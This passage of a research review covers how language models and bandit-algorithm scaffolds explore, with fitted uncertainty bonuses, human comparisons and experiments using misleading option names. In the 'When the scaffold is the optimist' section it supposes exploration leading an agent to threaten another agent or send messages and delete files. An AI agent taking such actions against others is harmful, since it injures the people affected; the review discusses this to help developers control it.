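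A high win-rate doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model explores as UCB does, since it measures only reward. The shape of the regret curve is better evidence. Nie and colleagues fitted each agent's regret after T rounds with a formula of the form

$$R(T) \approx \frac{\lambda (\log T)^p}{\Delta} + \beta T + c$$

where Δ is the gap between the best two arms, and λ, p, β and c are fitted. If β is near zero, the agent's mistakes become rarer over time, and if it is large, the agent keeps making them at a steady rate. Fine-tuning brought Flash into the first group. The Gemma models stayed in the second with nearly every kind of help.

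Fine-tuning teaches the model to explore without an algorithm's help. Flash trained on raw histories needs no exploration bonus in its prompt, so it would presumably still explore if a developer replaced the scaffold. It learned by imitating an optimistic algorithm. Reinforcement learning on bandits instead rewards results, and whether it teaches the same behavior is a separate question.

### Exploitation without exploration

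A model can do badly on a bandit problem because it never tries the best arm, or because it tries the arm and misreads the results. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025), who both worked on the 2024 test of GPT-4, test exploration and exploitation separately. The version published in 2026 covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, as well as smaller open models (Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1).

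In their simplest *exploitation puzzle*, the model is given the rewards from all five arms in every past round and has to pick the arm with the highest average. Exploring has no benefit, and the correct answer can be computed from the rewards. GPT-5-mini got every puzzle right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly and tended to do worse as the history got longer or the top two averages got closer.

This supports the suspicion that some of GPT-4's apparent exploration on raw lists in 2024 came from arithmetic errors. A model like GPT-5-mini should make far fewer of these errors, so if it picks an arm with a lower average in a bandit of this size, miscounting is an unlikely explanation. But the puzzles can't show whether it would ever pick such an arm, since they only test whether it can identify the best arm so far.

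The harder puzzles are contextual. In the basic version, the model sees two numbers on a screen and picks one of two buttons. Each button's reward is a linear function of the numbers plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The history again shows the rewards from both buttons. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. Ordinary linear regression gives an approximate upper limit on performance because the underlying reward functions are linear.

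Harris and Slivkins then tried two kinds of help on the older models. One was a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run Python. GPT-4 with the interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without it. The experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without the interpreter.

The other aid was a summary of past rounds. Counts and averages have no obvious equivalent when every round has a different context, so the scaffold needs another rule for what to keep. It showed either the past rounds most similar to the current one, the averages for groups of similar rounds, or only the most similar groups. With two buttons and 4,000 past rounds, far more than GPT-4 could take in at once, these summaries let it answer correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to between 60% and 85%.

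The summaries were much less effective on a larger problem with five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 past rounds. With the grouped averages alone, GPT-4o did little better than guessing. It got about 50% right with the most similar rounds and about 60% with the most similar groups. Linear regression clearly beat all three.

To test whether language models do better when the options have meanings, Harris and Slivkins wrote a puzzle set in a room with an animal, a tool, food and other objects, where the actions include petting the animal and using the tool. The rewards depend on which objects appear together. For example, using a key gives a high reward if there is a chest on the table, but not if there is also a bear in the room. Linear regression, which cannot represent such combinations properly, got only 70% right, and every language model did worse, including GPT-5.2. GPT-4o with the code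 interpreter did worst, so access to a tool is not enough if the model uses it badly. Regression also beat the language models on a version of the film task from BanditBench with 20 films. This supports the suspicion that the regression estimates, more than the bonuses, explain the large contextual gains that Nie and colleagues found.

These results probably understate what a current agent can do. The GPT-5 models had no code interpreter because they were not set up for tool use when the researchers ran the tests. The researchers also found them too slow or expensive for the larger experiments. A reasoning model that can run code might fit the regression itself.

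### Proposing options for an algorithm to test

In a bandit, the experimenter supplies the list of arms, but outside the laboratory an agent often has to come up with the options itself, and there may be far too many possible actions to try them all. Harris and Slivkins tested whether a model can narrow them down, a role they call an "exploration oracle". The model proposes a small set of candidates in a single call, and UCB1 then plays 1,000 rounds with those candidates as its arms.

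In one task, the model picks films from a list of 1,682, and the reward is a particular user's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With 10 candidates, UCB1 earned about 735 points from Mistral's films and 672 from Qwen's, compared with 570 from random ones. With 19 candidates, it earned about 675 and 678, compared with 600 from random films and 617 from one random film per genre. The prompt contains no information about the user, so the models can't have been matching films to individual tastes. They may just have picked films that most people like. Harris and Slivkins told the models to ignore popularity, which made little difference, but they did not compare the models' picks with a list of the highest-rated films.

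In another task, GPT-4o reads the abstract of a scientific paper and proposes titles. The reward measures how close a title's meaning is to that of the real one. In six areas of physics, GPT-4o's sets of five titles scored between 0.68 and 0.83, while titles that a program selected from other papers, for relevance and variety, scored between 0.39 and 0.52. But a single title from GPT-4o already scored between 0.63 and 0.81, with no alternatives for UCB1 to explore. Most of the success therefore came from a good first guess, and using five titles instead of one added at most 0.10.

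The models also did well at proposing answers to open-ended philosophical questions, where the target was a deliberately contrarian answer. Prompting for varied suggestions made little difference across the title and question tasks.

Harris and Slivkins make a good case for using models to propose options. The model supplies prior knowledge about which options are worth testing, and UCB1 does all the exploring. No rewards enter the model's context, so this is not evidence of in-context exploration.

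### When the scaffold is the optimist

This division of labour matters for the worry about other agents. Suppose a model lists ten ways of settling a dispute and ranks a threat last. UCB1 pulls every arm at least once, so the agent will make the threat, and it will later make it again. If one arm gives a reward of 0.7 on average and another always gives 0, UCB1 still pulls the second arm about 20 times in 1,000 rounds. UCB1 ignores the model's ranking, so the model can prevent the threat only by leaving it off the list.

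In *OLIVIA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the algorithm even more control. Their agent works through tasks by choosing among software tools, and the model writes out its reasoning before each choice. The scaffold then takes the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the network would normally produce its next word, and uses it as $x$ in the LinUCB formula. The agent uses the tool with the highest index. The scaffold updates its estimates after every step, but the model's weights never change. On four tool-use benchmarks, this agent did better than a standard one in which the model makes the choice.

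An agent like this is optimistic by design, because a positive α makes it favour tools with uncertain results, whatever the model inside it would choose. A researcher who fitted an uncertainty bonus to the agent's choices could well find a positive one and wrongly attribute it to the model. The model's reasoning wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the scaffold adds the bonus afterwards. In the benchmarks, choosing the wrong tool wastes a step and gets a reward of 0, but a tool that sends a message or deletes a file could do real harm and get the same reward.

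It is hard to tell how common such scaffolds are in practice. The survey by Chen and colleagues draws on more than 100 papers that combine language models with bandit algorithms, for uses that include choosing among models, prompts and tools. But these are research systems, and many of their choices, such as how to word their own prompts, pose little risk to other agents. The worry applies to scaffolds that experiment with actions towards others.

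Optimism is easier to control in a scaffold than in a model. A developer can read the value of α in the code and set it to zero, or remove dangerous actions from the list of candidates. The scaffold can also keep its counts between sessions, much as Yu and colleagues' agent carries its estimates from task to task. Exploration can then decrease across sessions, and across copies that share their counts.

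A developer can also use the code to find out which part of an agent causes it to explore, by running the agent on the same tasks with α set to zero. If the agent stops choosing unfamiliar actions, the scaffold's bonus was responsible. If it continues, the cause is more likely to be the model or the scaffold's reward estimates, and replacing only the model would help show which.

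## Human bandit experiments repeated with language models

Researchers have to estimate a model's own uncertainty bonus from its choices, because it isn't written in code as a scaffold's is. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two bandit experiments that psychologists had designed for people. They fitted the same formula to the choices of people, models and bandit algorithms. They added more runs in a 2026 revision.

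In the simple experiment, thinking gave the models a larger uncertainty bonus, in some cases well above the human one. In the harder experiment, every model had a negative bonus, while people had a positive one. The negative bonuses are hard to interpret because UCB, which has an uncertainty bonus built in, also got a negative value.

### From rewards to an uncertainty bonus

The formula treats each player as keeping two numbers for every machine, an estimate Q of its average reward and a standard deviation S that measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the simple experiment, Q starts at 0 and S at 10. When the player pulls a machine and gets a reward r, a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, updates that machine's numbers:

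$$\kappa = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + 10}, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \kappa\,(r - Q), \qquad S^2 \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,S^2$$

The 10 is the variance of the reward noise, and Q moves a fraction κ of the way towards each new reward. On the first pull κ is 100/110, or about 0.91, so a reward of 11 points raises Q to 10 and lowers S to about 3.0. Later rewards move Q less because S is already small.

A *softmax* then converts these numbers into the probability of choosing each machine k:

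$$P(a_t = k) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1}=k)\,]\}}{\sum_i \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_i + \phi S_i + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1}=i)\,]\}}$$

The uncertainty bonus is φ, in points per unit of S. The last term adds ρ points to whichever machine the player chose in the previous round, since people tend to repeat their choices. The inverse temperature β determines how reliably the player picks the machine with the highest total.

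Suppose a player has pulled machine 1 four times for a total of 49 points and machine 2 once for 11 points. Machine 1 then has a Q of about 12.0 and an S of 1.6, and machine 2 has a Q of 10.0 and an S of 3.0. With β at 0.4 and no repetition bonus, φ changes the next choice as follows:

| φ | Total for machine 1 | Total for machine 2 | Chance of choosing machine 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 20% |
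| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 1 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 45% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 59% |

The player with a φ of 0 still picks the worse-looking machine almost a third of the time, which is random exploration. The difference between 31% and 59% is directed exploration. If the player has just used machine 1 and has a ρ of 1, the 45% drops to 35%.

β multiplies everything in the brackets, so the effect of uncertainty on a choice depends on β times φ. When a player's β is close to zero, even a large φ has little effect on their choices.

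### The two experiments

In the simple experiment, each of two slot machines has a fixed average reward, drawn anew for each game from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of only about 3.2, so one pull reveals a lot about a machine's average. The human data come from 45 people who each played 20 games of ten rounds for a flat payment of $1.50. Each version of a language model played 300 games.

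The harder experiment has four machines whose averages start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drift at random, with a slow pull back towards 50. The best machine changes over time, so a player who never rechecks the others will miss the change. The human participants were 31 men, mostly students, who had taken a placebo as part of a drug study. They played 300 rounds and earned 5 cents for every 100 points. Each model version played 15 games.

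Zhang and colleagues told each model that it was "a real human agent" playing slot machines, then listed its past choices and rewards. They told the basic models to answer without explaining in one condition and allowed them to think out loud in the other. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have built-in thinking, they kept the prompt the same and changed the thinking setting. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks. The "human agent" wording may have encouraged the models to imitate people, but they used it both with and without thinking, so it can't by itself explain why the results differed between those conditions.

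| Player | φ, two fixed machines | Regret | φ, four drifting machines | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −8.0 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.11 | 12.7 | −10.5 | 2,473 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 1.20 | 11.9 | −6.6 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.2 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 11.0 | −6.1 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 1.67 | 15.7 | −2.8 | 1,504 |
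| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.36 | 19.7 | −4.2 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 1.10 | 15.7 | −2.9 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.4 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 2.55 | 16.6 | −3.5 | 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.5 | 1,532 |
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −10.0 | 2,308 |

### Thinking and the untried machine

With two fixed machines, the basic models had almost no uncertainty bonus (φ) when they answered directly. Thinking raised φ in all five comparisons, although only to 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human value, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had more than twice that value.

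Suppose that in the second round of a game, the first machine has just paid 10 points and the player has never tried the other one. With the fitted values, the formula predicts a 24% chance that a typical person will try the other machine. The chance is 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for DeepSeek-V3 when they answer directly, but 89% for DeepSeek-V3 thinking aloud, 85% for o3-mini on high thinking and over 99% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's values imply that it will try the other machine after almost any first reward. These are predictions from group averages, not observed frequencies.

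This is often a bad choice in a ten-round game. For a player who knows how the averages are distributed, testing the second machine after a first reward of 10 loses about 9 points on average, while the chance of finding a better machine is worth only about 7 points over the remaining eight rounds. So thinking increased regret in three of the five comparisons, most of all for DeepSeek-V3, where it rose from 10.9 to 16.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces regret, but in this experiment it clearly did so only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences are small, since a single pull of the worse machine adds 11.3 points of regret on average. In a 300-round version, where a better machine found early can be used for many more rounds, the models with advanced thinking came close to UCB's regret.

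Learning also appears as a motive in some of the written reasoning. In one game, Gemini had averaged −7 from two pulls of machine 1 and −5.67 from three pulls of machine 2. It chose machine 1, and the reason it gave was to get a better sense of the average of the machine it had tried less. In the other examples that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek picked the machine with the higher average.

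### Negative bonuses when rewards drift

With drifting rewards, the filter also increases S for every machine after each round, because the averages may have moved. With the noise and drift values that Zhang and colleagues use, S stays at about 2.2 for a machine that the player pulls every round. If the player then ignores the machine for 20 rounds, S rises to about 6.6. This increase makes the machine about 4 points more attractive at the human φ of 0.88, and about 11 points less attractive at DeepSeek-R1's φ of −2.5.

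Every model had a negative φ here, including the basic Gemini and DeepSeek models with chain of thought. Thinking usually moved φ towards zero. With chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini's φ instead fell from −8.0 to −10.5, but uncertainty had a weaker negative effect on its choices because β also fell, from 0.094 to 0.044, which moved the product of the two from −0.75 to −0.46.

Low values of φ in a complicated task do not necessarily show that language models avoid uncertainty. UCB cannot be averse to uncertainty, yet its φ was −10.0, lower than that of any model except GPT-4o-mini thinking aloud. UCB's bonus for a machine shrinks with more pulls and hardly recovers afterwards, because the algorithm treats the averages as fixed. A machine pulled 50 times early on still counts as well known 200 rounds later, however far its average has drifted. The filter accounts for the drift and counts the same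 machine as highly uncertain, so UCB appears to avoid uncertainty that its bonus does not measure.

The same may be true of the language models. Their prompt mentions only "uncertain rewards over time", the same words used in the prompt for the fixed machines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both the models and UCB commit too early because they assume fixed rewards. The rate at which both chose the best-looking machine peaked at around round 50, while people's rate stayed fairly steady. The participants didn't know the full details of the drift either, yet they went back to neglected machines. So the experiment shows a difference from people, but it can't separate an aversion to uncertain options from a failure to account for old information being out of date. Telling the models about the drift would be a simple way to check.

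The human bonus in this experiment is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Zhang and colleagues left out the repetition term, the bonus fell from 0.88 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. People may therefore be close to indifferent to uncertainty here, though their bonus is still well above every model's.

A positive φ was not necessary for doing well. Thinking lowered regret in every comparison, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people when they used it. Given standard errors of 125 to 250 points, there is no meaningful difference among the three models and people. All three models had a φ between −2.5 and −2.9.

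### The horizon task

Even a reliably positive φ could come from a taste for risk rather than a wish to learn. The *horizon task*, which psychologists introduced in 2014, separates these explanations by varying how many choices remain.

The player first sees four rewards from two machines and then makes either one or six choices. In the *unequal* condition, three of the rewards come from one machine and one from the other. A player who wants information should choose the less-seen machine more often with six choices left than with one, because what it learns is useful only for later choices. A player who likes uncertainty for its own sake should favour the less-seen machine equally in both cases. The *equal* condition, with two rewards from each machine, tests random exploration by checking whether choices become noisier when more of them remain.

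*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) pooled data from 1,392 people and found the established effects of the horizon on both directed and random exploration.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran the task on GPT-3 and found no sign of directed exploration, although the model earned more than people did. GPT-3 tended to choose the machine with the higher average, with a regression coefficient of 0.18 on the difference in reward. But the effect of the horizon on this tendency was −0.02, with an uncertainty of the same size, so GPT-3 apparently ignored how many choices were left. It also tended to repeat options it had already seen.

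Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, extended this to 35 models in a set of seven psychology experiments, one of which also measures optimistic updating. They asked for a single-token answer at temperature 0. Of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, all earned more than people on the horizon task except one of Google's. But they explored less than people, except that the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters showed more random exploration.

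These results agree with the simple experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the basic models had near-zero bonuses. The games in that experiment were also short and the first rewards informative, so the models lost little by exploring less.

The horizon results are less informative about the effect of thinking, because Coda-Forno and colleagues tried chain of thought only on two other tasks. It would be worth testing a model like DeepSeek-R1 on the horizon task. If it still preferred the untried machine with one choice left, the preference would be a fixed habit rather than a search for information. The difference matters when an agent is deciding whether to try an untested move against another agent, because a model that explores only to gain information has no reason to try the move at the end of an interaction.

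### Does a formula for people describe a language model?

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) defend applying models of human cognition to language models against the objection that these systems have little in common with a brain and pick their words partly at random. They argue that a theory of behaviour can make useful predictions before anyone understands the mechanism. They add that language models already influence human decisions, so their tendencies are worth studying whether or not they "possess" cognition.

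Zhang and colleagues make a more modest claim. They describe the fit as a projection, meaning that it finds the values of β, φ and ρ that best match a player's choices, without assuming that the player computes anything like Q or S. They first simulated 100 players who follow the formula exactly. The fit recovered the players' parameters accurately, with an average φ of 0.872 against a true value of 0.879, which shows that it works when the formula is right. They then fitted the formula to algorithms that don't follow it. With two fixed machines, UCB had a positive φ for every bonus size they tried, and making epsilon-greedy more random steadily lowered its β. They take this as evidence that the parameters keep their meaning even when the formula is wrong.

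The second check is less reassuring for φ. Epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty, so its φ should be about zero. Over 300 rounds with two fixed machines, φ was 3.3 for the purely greedy version, −4.5 with 10% random choices and 27 with 90%. The 27 matters little because β was only 0.012. The 3.3 is more troubling because it is close to DeepSeek-R1's 3.6 in the ten-round game. It probably arose because every algorithm had to pull each machine once before following its own rule. A player who always tries both machines once and then sticks with the better one will appear to value uncertainty.

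Some thinking models may be doing much the same. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula for how quickly a player's exploration declines, and classified o3-mini as exploring too little and settling too early on whichever machine was ahead. A player who tests each option once and then commits would produce both this result and o3-mini's high φ, though the two seem to conflict. As for the worry about other agents, such a player would still make the first attempt, but would be less persistent than UCB1.

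The comparison between thinking and not thinking is more reliable than the absolute values. A different formula that directly weighs the difference in uncertainty between the two machines also gave uncertainty a higher weight with thinking in all five comparisons. Including φ also helped to predict the choices of DeepSeek-R1, the model with the largest bonus. The formula gave its actual choices a typical probability of 70% without φ, 77% with φ, and 82% with both φ and repetition. For GPT-4o-mini without thinking, the extra terms made almost no difference.

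Another limitation is that the fit assumes every player expects an average of 0 points from an untried machine. A model that expected 10 would also try the machine early, and the fit would count most of that expectation as an uncertainty bonus. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected from each machine, so a high φ could reflect an uncertainty bonus, optimistic expectations, or both.

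### Fits on later models

Most of the models in these fits date from 2024 or early 2025, and several are small. The most recent is DeepSeek-V3.2, which Zhang and colleagues added in early 2026 for the 300-round version with two fixed machines. Thinking again raised φ in that test. They also varied the sampling temperature of the basic models and found no systematic change in the fitted values, so randomness in the output is unlikely to explain the effect of thinking.

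Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model on another two-armed bandit, with 200 runs of 100 rounds per setting. The model chose between two planets in search of gold and had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason before choosing. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, people divided their choices about evenly. But in at least 90% of its runs at temperature 0, each model chose the same planet in at least 80% of the rounds. The models almost always began with planet X, the first one named in the prompt. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

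Wang and colleagues fitted a formula with a learning rate and an inverse temperature but no uncertainty bonus. With equal planets, the learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperatures were almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed. They interpret this as nearly deterministic choice, though they accept that a richer formula might explain differently why the estimates reached the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe basic models as more random than people, because the models' β was between 0.21 and 0.27, against 0.44 for people. The two descriptions are compatible because the rewards are on different scales. With a β of 0.25 and a typical gap of 11 points between the machines, a model would choose the better machine about 94% of the time. With an inverse temperature of 5 and a gap of 0.5 between the planets' payout rates, it would choose the better planet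 about 92% of the time.

Models that answer without thinking first can still seek uncertainty when a task doesn't reward repeating past successes. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Traditional language models chose combinations mainly by uncertainty, while people also considered which elements would lead to further discoveries. All the models except OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did worse than people. Repeating a successful combination in this game discovers nothing, but repeating a successful choice in a bandit can earn more reward, so a model's uncertainty-seeking in one task is weak evidence of how it will explore in the other.

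In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to people and to newer models, including GPT-5. The formula has parameters for memory, choice biases and how closely choices follow the evidence, but no separate bonus for uncertainty.

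## Bandits whose options have meaningful names

In most bandit experiments, the buttons or slot machines have names that give no hint of their rewards. Outside the laboratory, options usually have informative names, and language models are trained on a lot of text about what such names tend to mean. *Semantic Bandits*, by Austin, Suleman and Cheung, tests how names affect exploration. Changing which name went with which of the three rewards took one model from a perfect score to the worst possible one.

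### Three arms and four kinds of name

The model had ten turns and three arms. In the main condition, the arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of an arm was enough to learn its reward. But the prompt described the rewards as random draws and gave no range. The researchers adapted this prompt from the one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024, so it listed each arm's number of pulls and average reward.

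They used four kinds of name:

- random strings, such as "f4tjo5"
- sentiment words, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- ranks, namely "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- names that call on world knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert"

In the helpful version, the arm with a reward of 75 had the best-sounding name. In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swapped names. Each test used one of three stories: a plain bandit, a farmer choosing a field, or a website recommending clothes to a customer in a stated climate. The plain bandit's arms did not have names that drew on world knowledge.

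The models were Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All three reasoned before answering, but Qwen3 and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly a hundred words), while Gemini had no limit. Gemini's better results may therefore be partly due to longer reasoning.

Austin and colleagues divide regret by the largest regret possible, so 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1 scores 0.15. It tries each arm once, losing 25 points on one arm and 50 on another out of a maximum possible loss of 500, and then stays with the best. Its uncertainty bonus never exceeds about 2 points here, which is too small to change its choice when the arms are 25 points apart. A model that matches UCB1's score has tried every arm and remembered which was best, but this is no evidence that it has an uncertainty bonus.

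### What the names did

The table gives regret after ten turns with positive rewards and no noise. Where there is a range, it covers the different stories.

| Names | Qwen3 | OLMo | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random strings | 0.15–0.16 | 0.29–0.47 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment, helpful | 0.09–0.14 | 0.10–0.43 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment, misleading | 0.29–0.34 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.13–0.15 |
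| Ranks, misleading | 0.71–0.90 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Fields, helpful | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Fields, misleading | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Clothes, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With random strings as names, Qwen3 tried all three arms in every run. With helpful ranks as names, it tried 1.0 to 1.6 arms on average, and with misleading ranks, 1.3 to 2.1. OLMo's score of 1.00 means that in all ten runs it chose the arm called "Highest Reward" ten times in a row and got 25 points each time, when the arm called "Lowest Reward" would have given 75.

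Believing a name like "Highest Reward" can be reasonable, because it is a plain statement about the reward, and getting 25 points doesn't contradict it until the model has seen another arm give more. If the ranks are either right or exactly reversed, trusting them without testing beats trying every arm once only if they are right more than 85% of the time. In a game of 100 turns, the figure rises to 98.5%, because a wrong choice loses more points while the test loses the same number. The sentiment words and the clothes are weaker statements about the reward than the ranks, so favoring them is better evidence of a bias.

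Adding a model's regret with helpful names to its regret with misleading names shows how much it learned from the rewards. The sum is 1 for an agent that picks by name and never switches, because swapping the names turns its best result into its worst. An agent that tries each arm once has a regret of 0.15 in both cases, so its sum is 0.30. In the farm and clothing stories, OLMo's sums are between 0.94 and 1.00 for every kind of meaningful name, so its choices hardly depended on the rewards. Qwen3's sums are 0.74 to 0.91 with ranks but only 0.38 to 0.44 with sentiment words.

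OLMo explored little even when the options were named with random strings, trying only 1.4 fields and 1.2 items of clothing on average. It mostly stuck with its first choice, and when the names were meaningful, they determined that choice.

Only the misleading clothing names swayed Gemini. Austin and colleagues print its reasoning from one run in which a customer in a cold climate wanted a shirt. After six turns, the flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and the midweight t-shirt 50, while the tank top, which would have given 75, was still untried. Gemini rejected the tank top as "a poor candidate for exploration" because of the cold. On the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that two trials were few and that the shirt's true average might be higher. That is close to the argument for an uncertainty bonus, but Gemini applied it to the flannel shirt, whose name suited the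 climate, rather than to the tank top, which it had never tried.

Gemini was also less able to resist misleading names when it had more options. With five arms and misleading ranks, its regret in the plain bandit was 0.60 instead of 0.27, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average. Qwen3 relied on names more when it saw a raw history instead of a summary. With misleading field names, its regret rose from 0.28 with the summary to 0.82 with the raw history, possibly because the summary shows a count of zero beside each untried field.

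Each of these figures comes from ten runs, and the researchers say firm statistical claims would need more. The gap between 0.16 and 0.90 is too large to be chance, and the pattern held when they added noise to the rewards. The difference between Gemini's 0.17 and 0.27 could easily be chance. The researchers count Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as a frontier reasoning model, but it is a lightweight one, so the results don't show how much names would affect the largest models.

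### Why a loss restarts the search

The researchers also ran the experiment with rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms are the same, so UCB1 still scores 0.15. The language models explored much more.

| Condition | Regret, positive rewards | Regret, negative rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, misleading ranks | 0.71–0.90 | 0.15–0.20 |
| OLMo, misleading ranks | 0.79–1.00 | 0.28–0.42 |
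| OLMo, random strings | 0.29–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| Qwen3, misleading clothes | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Gemini, misleading clothes | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, helpful ranks | 0.00–0.03 | 0.14–0.15 |

The extra exploration lowers reward when the names are accurate. After getting −25 from the arm called "Highest Reward", Qwen3 tested the other two arms in nearly every run, although their names indicated lower rewards. It seems to have expected the best arm to give more than −25. Austin and colleagues call this an expected-scale bias, meaning that the model judges a reward against what it expects rewards to normally be. It presumably learned this expectation from conventions in its training text, but they didn't examine any of that text.

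A greedy learner with no uncertainty bonus would show the same pattern if it assumed that untried arms give a reward of 0. Any positive first reward beats 0, so the learner never switches arms. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1, where such a learner misses the better action half the time. When every reward is negative, the same starting value of 0 is optimistic and encourages exploration, as *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) points out. On the three arms here, this learner would have an expected regret of 0.50 with positive rewards and 0.15 with negative ones. OLMo's figures for fields with random names are 0.47 and 0.14. The fit is worse in the other stories, and Qwen3 doesn't fit at all with random strings, because it tried every arm even when the rewards were positive.

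To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers forced the model to choose the best-sounding arm first and set the reward themselves, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They then checked whether the model switched arms on its next turn, with 20 runs per setting. Qwen3 and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was negative, with an abrupt change at zero. Gemini showed a smaller effect, and only with the clothes. The size of the reward had no steady effect, although there were weak and inconsistent signs of another threshold near 1.

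The size of the rewards did seem to matter in the full games. When the rewards were 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, Qwen3's regret with misleading ranks was 0.35 to 0.45, about half its level with rewards a hundred times larger. Perhaps 25 looks more like a decent score than 0.25 does. Telling the model the range of possible rewards would be a good test, since the range determines how good a score is. For example, −25 is an excellent result on a scale from −100 to 0.

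People also search more when they face losses. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) analysed 198 people who made 100 choices in each of 12 problems. Of these, 63% switched between options more often when the payoffs were losses, and 35% switched more often when they were gains. The average difference was small and reversed after about 60 choices. Fear of losses didn't explain the pattern, because formulas that gave losses extra weight failed to reproduce it. It was reproduced by a simpler rule that people tend to stay after a result at least as good as the previous one and switch after a worse one.

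That rule can't explain the forced first choice, because there is no previous result to compare with. A comparison with the other arms' rewards, the kind of bias that *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found in a bandit task, can't explain it either, since the model hasn't seen any of those rewards. The model's standard of comparison must come from its training or the wording of the prompt. Lejarraga and Hertwig offer another explanation, which they call speculative, that applies better here. A searcher with an aspiration level stops at the first option that is good enough, and no option is good enough when they all bring losses.

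### Telling the model to doubt the names

Austin and colleagues tried adding a warning to the prompt that the names might mislead and need not match the rewards. They also tried the same warning with "Make sure to explore" added.

| Condition | Regret, no addition | Warning | Warning and instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, misleading ranks | 0.71–0.90 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.19–0.25 |
| OLMo, misleading ranks | 0.79–1.00 | 0.43–0.87 | 0.17–0.25 |
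| Gemini, misleading clothes | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, helpful ranks | 0.00–0.03 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.17–0.21 |

The warning alone did not reliably lower regret. In the clothing story it lowered OLMo's regret with misleading ranks only from 1.00 to 0.87, and with misleading field names Qwen3's regret rose from 0.28 to 0.45, though ten runs leave room for chance. Adding the instruction to explore got the models to try nearly every arm in most conditions, so they were evidently able to explore but did not do so without the instruction. Following that instruction does not require working out when exploring is worthwhile, and Gemini explored too much. With sentiment words it had already matched UCB1, and the instruction raised its regret to between 0.17 and 0.20.

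### Optimism about some options only

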